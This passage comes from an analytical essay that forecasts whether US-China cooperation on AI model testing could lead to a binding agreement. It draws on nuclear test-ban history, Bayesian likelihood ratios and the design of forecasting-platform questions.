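Each side had good reasons to take part whether or not a treaty followed. The Americans got a rare view of Chinese weapons work. In Hecker's view, the Chinese mainly wanted to learn how American laboratories trained people and organised research. China's weapons scientists also began working with Russian ones in the early 1990s and were still doing so in 2020. They worked mostly on science relevant to weapons and apparently said little about the security and safeguards work that the Americans cared about.

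### What China accepted in the test ban

China's best-known decision to accept a limit on its weapons came in the same period. In October 1993 it promised to help conclude a comprehensive test ban by 1996. The laboratory exchange cannot explain that promise, because it began in July 1994. Medeiros (2001) also notes in *Rebuilding Bilateral Consensus* that Chinese and American officials had been discussing arms control since the early 1980s.

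China kept testing nuclear weapons once or twice a year while it negotiated the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty (Johnson 2013, *Embedding the CTBT in norms law and practice*). Hecker cites research by Hui Zhang of Harvard showing that the last series of tests helped China develop smaller, lighter and safer warheads. The final test was on 29 July 1996, less than a month before the talks ended. China signed the treaty on 24 September, the second country to do so after the United States, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China's Signature on Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*.

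*China and the CTBT Negotiations*, from the Stanford research centre CISAC, says that China fought hardest over two issues late in the talks. China feared that other countries would abuse on-site inspections, and it insisted that the treaty take full effect only once every country able to test had joined. The second demand, which some other governments shared, is a large part of why the treaty is not in force 30 years later.

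China gave something up by signing the test ban treaty. It had carried out about 45 tests, against 1,054 by the United States and 715 by the Soviet Union, and Hecker thinks the shortage of test data is still the greatest limitation on China's efforts to maintain its warheads without testing. A sceptic can still say that China finished the tests it most needed, signed when it had little to lose, and never ratified, though the United States has not ratified either. The US government has recently accused China of very small secret tests, but there is no public sign that it has gone back to large ones.

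China's acceptance of the ban counts against the view that Beijing will never accept a limit while it is behind. The ban applied the same rule to everyone but left China with less data than its rivals. Arnett, writing for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, called China's acceptance a watershed in its arms control policy. By then, however, China had a deterrent it considered sufficient, and it is unlikely to see its position in AI the same way.

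### Did Chinese experts learn or adapt?

In the 1990s the Harvard political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston asked whether China's growing cooperation on arms control came from learning or adaptation. Officials learn when they change their aims, for example by coming to believe that a test ban makes China safer. If they adapt, they keep the same aims but find that cooperation now serves those aims better, perhaps because refusing would damage China's reputation.

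If years of contact changed what Chinese officials wanted, more contact on AI might in time make them want limits. But if they only adapted to outside pressure, their willingness to accept limits could disappear when that pressure eased.

Johnston (2007), in *Social States*, distinguishes three ways contact can change behaviour. Officials may mimic others, respond to their peers' approval or disapproval, or be persuaded, and only persuasion is clearly learning. Johnston studied Chinese diplomats in four security bodies and negotiations, including the test ban talks, and concluded that their growing contact with foreign colleagues led China to accept commitments that constrained it more. He thought material interests alone could not explain this.

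China's own explanations sound more like adaptation. CISAC's account, which is sympathetic to Beijing, says China suspended testing partly to show its intent to "adapt itself to the world trend". It also says China wanted a peaceful environment for economic growth and already had an effective nuclear force. Other scholars give more credit to American rewards and penalties.

Both processes probably played a part, and Senior Colonel Zou Yunhua's career shows how contact could matter. She served in the Group of Scientific Experts and then on China's negotiating team, where she worked on verification (Zou (1999), in *Chinese Perspectives on the South Asian Nuclear Tests*). She could use what she had learned from foreign seismologists in the treaty talks. Most of the Chinese scientists who sign IDAIS statements have no comparable government post. Johnston's findings would be more relevant if officers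 or ministry staff with a role in negotiations began attending technical meetings on AI.

### The five cases compared

The degrees in the table are approximate, because the scale describes AI testing.

| Contact | Degree | Result | Years to result | What else changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva Conference of Experts, 1958 | 4 | Partial ban, in force 1963 | 5 | Cuban Missile Crisis; fear of fallout; underground tests left out |
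| Group of Scientific Experts, from 1976 | 4, later 5 | Comprehensive ban, signed 1996, not in force | 20 to signature | Cold War ended; major powers paused testing |
| Seismic stations, 1986; Joint Verification Experiment, 1988 | 5, then 7 | Threshold treaty, signed 1974, in force 1990 | 4 from the stations, 2 from the experiment | US–Soviet relations improved; missile treaty with inspections |
| Biological weapons experts, 1992–93 | 4 | None; protocol abandoned 2001 | None | New US administration |
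| US–China laboratory exchange, 1994–99 | 4 | None | None | Spying charges |

American and Soviet scientists who took measurements at each other's sites were helping to complete a treaty that already existed. Their leaders had signed the threshold treaty 12 years before the first station went in. It took effect two to four years after the measurements, compared with five and 20 years for the two expert groups on nuclear testing, but the earlier signing makes this weak evidence that work on sites does better than expert meetings. American and Chinese scientists also worked side by side in Beijing in 1998, but they had no such treaty to complete, and their project ended in the next political crisis.

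An existing limit may therefore matter more than where experts meet. A binding agreement could be fairly close if American and Chinese evaluators tested an unreleased model against a threshold that both governments had already accepted. If they ran the same test without a threshold, the exchange could end as the laboratory programme did.

### How much is a base rate from five cases worth?

The base rate, meaning the share of similar past cases that ended in a binding agreement, is two in five, or 40 per cent. This counts the comprehensive ban as a failure because it was signed but still needs ratification. Counting it as a success would raise the rate to 60 per cent. Excluding the threshold treaty, because its limit came before the cooperation, would instead lower the rate to one in four, or 25 per cent.

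Even if the five cases were a random sample, they would be weak evidence of the true rate. A forecaster who began by treating every rate from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely, and then saw two successes in five cases, should put a 90 per cent probability on the true rate being between about 15 and 73 per cent.

The cases are also not a random sample, because historians remember technical talks that came before famous treaties or collapsed in scandal, and pay less attention to the many that faded away. A complete list would probably contain more failures, so 40 per cent is probably too high for a contact chosen without knowing how it ended. The three nuclear testing cases involve the same two governments and much of the same seismology, so they provide less evidence than three unrelated cases would.

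The 40 per cent base rate is also not a likelihood ratio. Calculating one would require knowing how often rivals cooperate when no treaty follows and how often they reach treaties without cooperating first. Technical cooperation is not a necessary step towards a treaty. Nixon and Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty before any joint measurement, and governments agreed the Biological Weapons Convention with no means of verifying it. The base rate is therefore at most a loose starting point for a calculation about AI.

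### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Seismic stations around the world can detect a 150-kiloton explosion without the testing country's permission. Training a dangerous AI model sends out no such signal, and anyone who has a copy of the model can duplicate it. Even if evaluators find a model safe, someone could retrain a copy within days to remove its safeguards. A treaty that limited what models can do would therefore need more cooperation between evaluators than the test bans needed between seismologists.

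Cooperation on AI testing is also riskier because models can be copied. Soviet visitors to Nevada could measure an American bomb without being able to take it, but an evaluator with full access to a model's files might be able to copy the entire model. The spying charges of 1999 ended an exchange about guarding nuclear materials. American agencies have already accused Chinese companies of copying US models, so an exchange involving unreleased models would easily attract similar accusations.

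In the nuclear cases, governments owned the weapons and the test sites, so they could open them to inspectors. Private companies build the leading AI models, and they have trade secrets to protect from each other as well as from foreign states. The biological weapons talks are a closer parallel, because inspectors would have needed to enter commercial laboratories. Those talks failed partly because the United States thought inspections would reveal too much confidential information and detect too few violations.

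Measurements of AI also go out of date much faster. A kiloton meant the same in 1990 as in 1974, so the threshold treaty still made sense when it took effect 16 years after it was signed. The leading AI models made large gains in the British institute's software tests within about two years. If evaluators took as long to agree on methods as the Group of Scientific Experts did, their tests would be for models that nobody used any more. An AI treaty would need a way to revise its tests, and the two governments would have to keep cooperating after they signed it.

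Cooperation is easier in AI. American scientists needed Moscow's consent to put instruments in Kazakhstan, but anyone can download and test many of China's best models. The United States and China could therefore reach degree 5 without either government giving up much, so a joint test of a downloadable model would be a weaker sign of a coming treaty than the 1986 stations were.

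## How far should each degree of engagement move a forecast?

Five historical cases are too few to show how often rivals measure things together without reaching a treaty, so a forecaster has to estimate that rate and apply it consistently. Chinese engagement can raise the forecast only so far, because an agreement also needs a willing US government.

### Updating by odds

The odds of an event are the probability that it will happen divided by the probability that it won't. A 5 per cent chance means odds of 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. When news arrives, Bayes' rule gives the new odds:

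posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the forecaster's odds before the news, and the posterior odds are the odds after it. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the news if an agreement is coming, divided by its probability if none is coming.

In an illustrative example, a forecaster puts the chance of a binding agreement by the end of 2030 at 5 per cent and wants to know how much to raise it if American and Chinese evaluators jointly test the same model before the end of 2028. The forecaster thinks the chance of such a test is 60 per cent if an agreement is coming and 20 per cent if not, a likelihood ratio of 3. A test would therefore triple the odds of an agreement from 1:19 to 3:19, raising the forecast to 3/22, or about 13.6 per cent.

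The probability that 2028 ends without a joint test is 0.4 if a binding agreement is coming and 0.8 if it isn't. The ratio is 0.5, so that outcome would lower the forecast to about 2.6 per cent.

The rise and the fall, weighted by their probabilities, have to balance. The forecaster gives a joint test a probability of 0.22, and 0.22 × 13.6 plus 0.78 × 2.6 comes back to 5 per cent. Anyone who would raise a forecast after an event must therefore be ready to lower it if the event doesn't occur. This is easy to forget, because missed dates usually get less news coverage than announcements. The Star's *US and China race to shape AI agenda ahead of Xi-Trump talks* (2026) reported in October that the two governments were discussing AI cooperation as a possible result of the Shenzhen meeting. A forecaster who raised their forecast because of that report should have reversed part of the increase in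 late November, when the meeting had produced no joint text on AI.

The hardest number to estimate is the 0.2, the chance of a joint test when no agreement is coming. If it were 0.4, the ratio would be 1.5 and a joint test would raise the forecast only to 7.3 per cent, while at 0.1 the forecast would reach 24 per cent. Governments might run a joint test for prestige or to learn about each other's models, so a forecaster who thinks only about treaties will tend to set this number too low.

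### Where a starting figure might come from

Several public platforms host forecasts of an AI agreement. Metaculus scores its members on their accuracy, while Manifold's users bet play money, and the price of a bet serves as a probability. The dates below show when each figure appeared on its platform.

- 4 June 2026, on Metaculus: "US and China reach an agreement to limit frontier AI development before 2029?" 9 per cent, from 144 forecasters.
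- 5 June 2026, on Metaculus: "US-China AGI-limiting treaty signed before 2030?" 5 per cent, from 110 forecasters. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people across most intellectual work.)
- July 2026, in Metaculus' *Before 2029, will a new international organization focused on AI safety*: the founding of such a body, with three or more G7 members taking part. 35 per cent, from 86 forecasters.
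- 10 March 2026, in Manifold's *AI Singularity (props)*: an agreement signed by at least the US and Chinese governments before 2027, "restricting frontier AI research to mitigate extinction risks". 6 per cent, from about ten traders.
- March 2026, in Manifold's *Will there be an international moratorium on frontier AGI development* "by EOY 2033?" 23 per cent, from nine traders.
- August 2025, in Metaculus' *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* (2024) "that controls or monitors AI development in the following years?" 17 per cent for 2030, 25 per cent for 2035 and 42 per cent for 2040.

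The two forecasts from June 2026 are the most useful. Forecasters gave the treaty a lower probability than the agreement even though the treaty had an extra year, presumably because "treaty" and "AGI-limiting" rule out more outcomes. A binding agreement as defined at the start is broader than an AGI-limiting treaty because it could cover any legal obligation concerning advanced AI. The example also allows one more year. But a binding agreement must bind both countries, whereas the treaty needs only their signatures. A prior of 5 per cent is reasonable on this evidence, as is 3 or 10 per cent.

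The other figures are less suitable. The moratorium in Manifold's question could happen without China, because a US-led coalition that threatened to enforce it on others would count. The 35 per cent forecast is for a new organisation that neither China nor the United States need join, so it is mainly evidence that forecasters think institutions are much more likely than limits.

The oldest of the treaty questions implies a 17 per cent chance of a treaty by 2030, then only about a 10 per cent chance between 2030 and 2035 if there is none by 2030, and about 23 per cent in the five years after that. The drop between 2030 and 2035 is hard to explain. Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Futures* reports 22 forecasters on this question, so it is more likely that few people had compared the three dates.

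### Four announcements with one cause

A forecaster might give a modest ratio of 1.3 to each of four events from late 2026: the New York talks, the agreement on a dialogue, the agreement on an incident channel, and Bessent's speech about exchanging testing methods. Multiplied together, the four ratios come to 2.86, which raises a 5 per cent forecast to about 13 per cent. That is nearly as much as the joint test in the example raises it, even though no evaluator has tested anything.

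But if all four came from one decision by Trump and Xi to improve relations, they count once, and the forecast should rise only to about 6.4 per cent.

Events may also share an earlier cause. Before the September talks, the Center for American Progress (2026) cited accelerating AI development and recent incidents with rogue AI as reasons discussion was urgent. The same pressures could help explain why scientists in London issued a statement in April asking for compulsory testing thresholds, and why the Chinese governance framework of September paid more attention to loss of control. A forecaster who counts the talks, the statement and the framework separately may be treating the effects of one cause as three independent signals.

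Events are rarely wholly independent or wholly redundant, so a forecaster should calculate each ratio assuming the earlier events are already known. Once the two governments had announced a dialogue, for example, an American official was likely to speak hopefully about its agenda whether or not a treaty was coming, so the ratio for Bessent's speech should be close to 1. If the first event keeps its ratio of 1.3 and the other three get 1.05 each, the forecast rises to 7.3 per cent.

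Researchers call this error "correlation neglect". *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) analyses it in people who take advice from AI systems. There too, the value of advice depends on how much it adds to the information a person already has, rather than on how accurate it is alone.

### What evidence about China alone can do

An agreement needs two willing governments and a deal that both can accept. Suppose there is a 0.5 chance that China would accept binding limits, a 0.2 chance that the United States would, and a 0.5 chance that negotiators could find a workable deal. If the three are independent, the chance of an agreement is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5, or 5 per cent.

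Even if Beijing proved beyond doubt that it was willing, raising the first number to 1, the forecast would rise only to 10 per cent. On these assumptions, no evidence about China alone can have a likelihood ratio above about 2.1.

This limit holds even if the three conditions aren't independent. An agreement requires Chinese willingness, so a forecaster who becomes certain of that willingness should divide their forecast by the probability they had given it. A forecast of 5 per cent rises to 10 per cent if that probability was 0.5, and to 20 per cent if it was 0.25. After seeing proof of Chinese willingness, a reader who shares McGuire's view that Beijing uses safety talks as a tactic should therefore raise their forecast by a larger factor than a reader who expected it.

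Proof of American willingness would raise the forecast in the example from 5 to 25 per cent, because most of the doubt is about the United States. A joint test can therefore raise the forecast more than a step China takes alone, since American evaluators would have to take part and their government would have to let them. If a joint test raised the estimate for China to 0.65 and for the United States to 0.4, the forecast would be 13 per cent, close to the result of the first example.

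American willingness could also change before the deadline. The biological weapons talks of 2001 showed how much a change of president can matter, and Trump's term ends in January 2029, nearly two years before the end of 2030. A joint test in 2027 would therefore be better evidence of the present administration's willingness than of its successor's.

### Suggested weights for the seven degrees

The ranges in this table are judgements, because there is no record of past AI agreements from which to calculate them. Another forecaster could reasonably choose different ranges.

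| Degree | Suggested ratio | A 5% forecast becomes | Reason for the range | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Individuals take part | 1.0–1.05 | 5.0–5.2% | Experts attend whether or not a treaty is likely | Routine since 2023 |
| 2. The state nominates experts | 1.0–1.1 | 5.0–5.5% | Almost every invited country does so, and it commits them to nothing | China has a nominee on the International AI Safety Report's panel |
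| 3. An organisation represents China | 0.9–1.2 | 4.5–5.9% | It makes contact easier but could also take the place of commitments | CnAISDA has existed since February 2025 |
| 4. Officials exchange testing methods | 1.2–1.8 | 5.9–8.7% | Both governments must agree, and each discloses something | Bessent expects it; China has not confirmed it |
| 5. Both sides test the same models | 1.3–3 | 6.4–13.6% | Both must do technical work together; the sacrifice depends on the test | Nothing announced |
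| 6. Mutual recognition | 2.5–6 | 12–24% | Each government relies on its rival's evaluators | Nothing announced; the chair of a Chinese standards group has suggested exploring it |
| 7. Access to unreleased models | 4–10 | 17–34% | Each side risks commercial and perhaps military secrets | Nothing announced; Beijing has discussed tighter limits on foreign access |

Forecasters should use the ratio for the highest degree the two countries reach and not multiply it by the ratios for lower degrees. If evaluators exchange methods in March and test a model together in June, the exchange was probably preparation for the test. Degrees 1 to 3 had also occurred well before June 2026, so anyone who starts from that month's Metaculus forecasts should leave out the ratios for those degrees.

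Events at every degree can mislead. At the first three, as noted earlier, organisers may invite people who already agree, a nominee may show only that Beijing wants a seat, and CnAISDA, though permitted to talk, may have no mandate to negotiate.

An exchange of methods should barely move a forecast if each side only hands over guidance it has already published. Even a successful exchange might not bring a treaty closer. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* objects to McGuire's proposal that the dialogue should aim for constraints on both countries' AI, because that would treat the dialogue like an arms control negotiation. If the officials in charge agree with Brookings, they could hold useful technical talks for years without agreeing to any limits.

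The values for joint tests range from about 1.3 for a language test on a downloadable model to 3 for a test of hacking ability. It would also matter who ran the test. A joint test is informative because it involves direct contact between the Chinese and American governments, and they would have avoided that contact if Singapore's institute tested a model with Chinese evaluators and later with American ones.

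Mutual recognition could be a trade measure. Governments accept each other's test reports for many ordinary goods so that exporters don't have to test twice, and they could do the same for AI in toys or medical software. Recognition of that kind would justify a ratio not much above 1. The range in the table is for recognition of tests for severe dangers, such as help with biological weapons.

Access to an unreleased model would be a misleading signal if it came from a company acting alone. A Chinese developer that wanted foreign customers might pay for a foreign evaluation that its government merely tolerated. A government could also offer a model that was unreleased because it was unimpressive. The strongest signal would be access, approved by both governments, to models near the best each country had.

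### Which questions are worth asking?

A likelihood ratio measures how much an event would change a forecast, but not how likely the event is. A forecaster deciding what to watch needs to consider both. The value of information combines them by measuring how much uncertainty the answer to a question should remove, on average.

Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026), in *CruxBench*, measure uncertainty by entropy, which is zero when a forecaster is certain and highest at 50 per cent:

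H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Here p is the current forecast. If q is the probability of the event, p₁ the forecast if it happens and p₀ the forecast if it doesn't, then:

value of information = H(p) − q × H(p₁) − (1 − q) × H(p₀)

Dividing the result by H(p) gives the share of the uncertainty that the answer should resolve. The next table does this for three events, again using illustrative probabilities and a prior of 5 per cent.

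| Event | Probability if an agreement is coming | Probability if not | Ratio | Overall chance | Forecast if it happens | Forecast if not | Share of uncertainty resolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange of methods | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 52% | 7.8% | 2.1% | 4.6% |
| Joint test | 0.6 | 0.2 | 3 | 22% | 13.6% | 2.6% | 9.0% |
| Access to an unreleased model | 0.2 | 0.02 | 10 | 3% | 34% | 4.1% | 6.6% |

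Access to an unreleased model has by far the highest likelihood ratio, but it probably won't happen, and forecasters would learn little from its absence. Whether a joint test will take place is a more useful question. Even the modest exchange of methods is worth asking about, mostly because a failure to hold one would be a bad sign.

The Forecasting Research Institute, an American organisation that studies forecasting, used this kind of measure to look for informative questions about AI. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes the method. The researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. Each gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then named earlier events that would change that probability considerably. These events form a tree, in which each event makes extinction more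 or less likely.

The researchers turned the suggestions into 75 precise questions. Eight superforecasters estimated how likely each event was and how each answer would change their forecast of extinction. The researchers compared 13 of these questions with ten of the most popular AI questions from two forecasting platforms. Nine of the 13 scored higher than all ten popular ones. Among questions with answers due by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative.

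The nine-fold difference comes from eight people who spent at most a minute on each question, so its size is very uncertain. The target they considered was also extinction, not a treaty. The general lesson probably carries over to a treaty, though, because popular questions are often about events that matter in themselves. A summit between Trump and Xi attracts more forecasters than a technical exercise in Singapore, but it may be less informative about binding limits.

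The scores also suggest that any one event is unlikely to resolve much uncertainty. The best question in the comparison, about an AI disaster with many deaths and a weak response, resolved only 6.3 per cent of the superforecasters' uncertainty. The joint test in the example scores 9 per cent. Although the two targets differ, this is some reason to suspect that the values 0.6 and 0.2 overstate how informative the test would be.

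Two practices from the study would help with questions about China. The interviewers looked for events that the expert thought at least 10 per cent likely, sometimes assuming that an earlier event had occurred. Given the numbers in the table, this threshold would exclude access to an unreleased model until a joint test had made it more plausible. The question writers also drafted several versions of each question, imagined cases in which a literal reading would give the wrong answer, and adjusted thresholds that made one answer almost certain.

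AI models are not yet a substitute for this work. Dai and colleagues had eight models propose informative questions about 293 events on Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet real money. They checked how far the market's price moved when each answer became known. Leading models from early 2026, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, only narrowly beat a baseline that used random moments instead.

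Platforms can also ask about two events at once. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) includes four conditional pairs, in which forecasters estimate the chance of extinction if an earlier event happens and again if it doesn't. In another Metaculus pair, 11 forecasters put the chance of a US–China AI treaty at 1 per cent if the United States banned TikTok or forced its sale, and at 5 per cent otherwise. The condition was met, and no treaty followed. With a similar pair for a joint test, analysts could calculate the crowd's likelihood ratio by dividing the odds of a treaty if the test happens by the odds before the result is known.

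### Lessons from existing questions

Manifold's question *US-China Track 1 AI dialogue commits to shared AI safety benchmark* (2026) comes close to this subject. It is about whether the official dialogue will produce a joint commitment to a shared test or evaluation framework by the end of 2027. The price was 25 per cent in April 2026, but nobody had traded, so it was not a forecast. The automated system that wrote the question estimated 7 per cent, partly because shared technical standards have been much rarer than general communiqués.

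Its criteria are carefully written in most respects. A vague promise to work towards safety doesn't count, and neither does each country recognising the other's separate standards. A promise to develop a test together counts only if the text specifies the method, technical parameters or thresholds.

Events since April have exposed two weak points in the criteria. The criteria name the secretaries of state and commerce and the national security adviser as examples of Americans who could endorse the text, but the treasury secretary has led the talks, so traders might argue over whether his endorsement is enough. The criteria also count two matching statements as a joint one if the governments publish them within 24 hours. According to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, the White House published the results of the September summit on a Friday and China's State Council confirmed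 them on the Saturday. With a 12-hour time difference, a deal announced that way could miss the 24-hour limit by a few hours and not count.

A Polymarket question that ended on 22 May 2026, reproduced in Struct's *Will Trump announce a US China AI safety channel*, left room for a different dispute. It counted a dialogue as well as a communication channel, but required Trump or his administration to announce it. The clearest announcement that month came from Beijing, so the answer could depend on how traders read Bessent's remarks. Good Judgment Open (2025) had a better rule for its question on a US–China agreement, counting an agreement only if both countries publicly acknowledged it.

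### Four proposed questions

These questions borrow the two-sided rule where it fits, and all of them exclude plans and expectations.

1. Before 1 January 2028, will the US and Chinese governments both confirm that they have exchanged methods for testing AI models?

Each government must state, on an official website or through a named official, that the exchange took place. The two statements may appear up to 60 days apart. Officials or evaluators from both countries must have taken part, and at least one statement must name a kind of test or an institution that runs tests. Talks that cover only incidents, military decisions or AI safety in general do not count. If one government denies that testing came up, the answer is no.

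2. Before 1 January 2029, will official evaluators from both countries publish results from testing the same AI model under a method they agreed in advance?

The American side must include CAISI or another federal body. The Chinese side must include a government body or one of CnAISDA's eight founding members. Successors to any of these count. The results may appear in one report or in two that refer to each other. An exercise with other countries qualifies if both the American and Chinese sides ran tests. Separate tests of a downloadable model, such as CAISI's work on DeepSeek, do not qualify. Whoever settles the question should record what the test measured, since that determines whether the ratio is nearer 1.3 or 3.

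3. Before 1 January 2028, will the network of AI safety institutes publicly list an institution from mainland China as a member, observer or participant in a joint test?

The network or a member's government must publish the listing. Individual experts who attend a session or sign a paper do not count, and neither does a CnAISDA event that network members attend. A yes would mostly be evidence about the current members and should get a ratio of about 1.1, unless the listing is for a joint test that also meets the conditions of the second question.

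4. Before 1 January 2030, will official evaluators from either country test a model from the other country before its release, with both governments' consent?

Official evaluators are defined as in the second question. The developer must have its headquarters in the other country, and the evaluators must have had access at least one day before the public or paying customers did. Both governments must acknowledge the arrangement, though they need not publish the results. A leak, a stolen copy or a test that a company bought privately does not count. The answer will probably be no, so for now the question is most useful as half of a conditional pair, in which forecasters assume that the joint test has already taken place.
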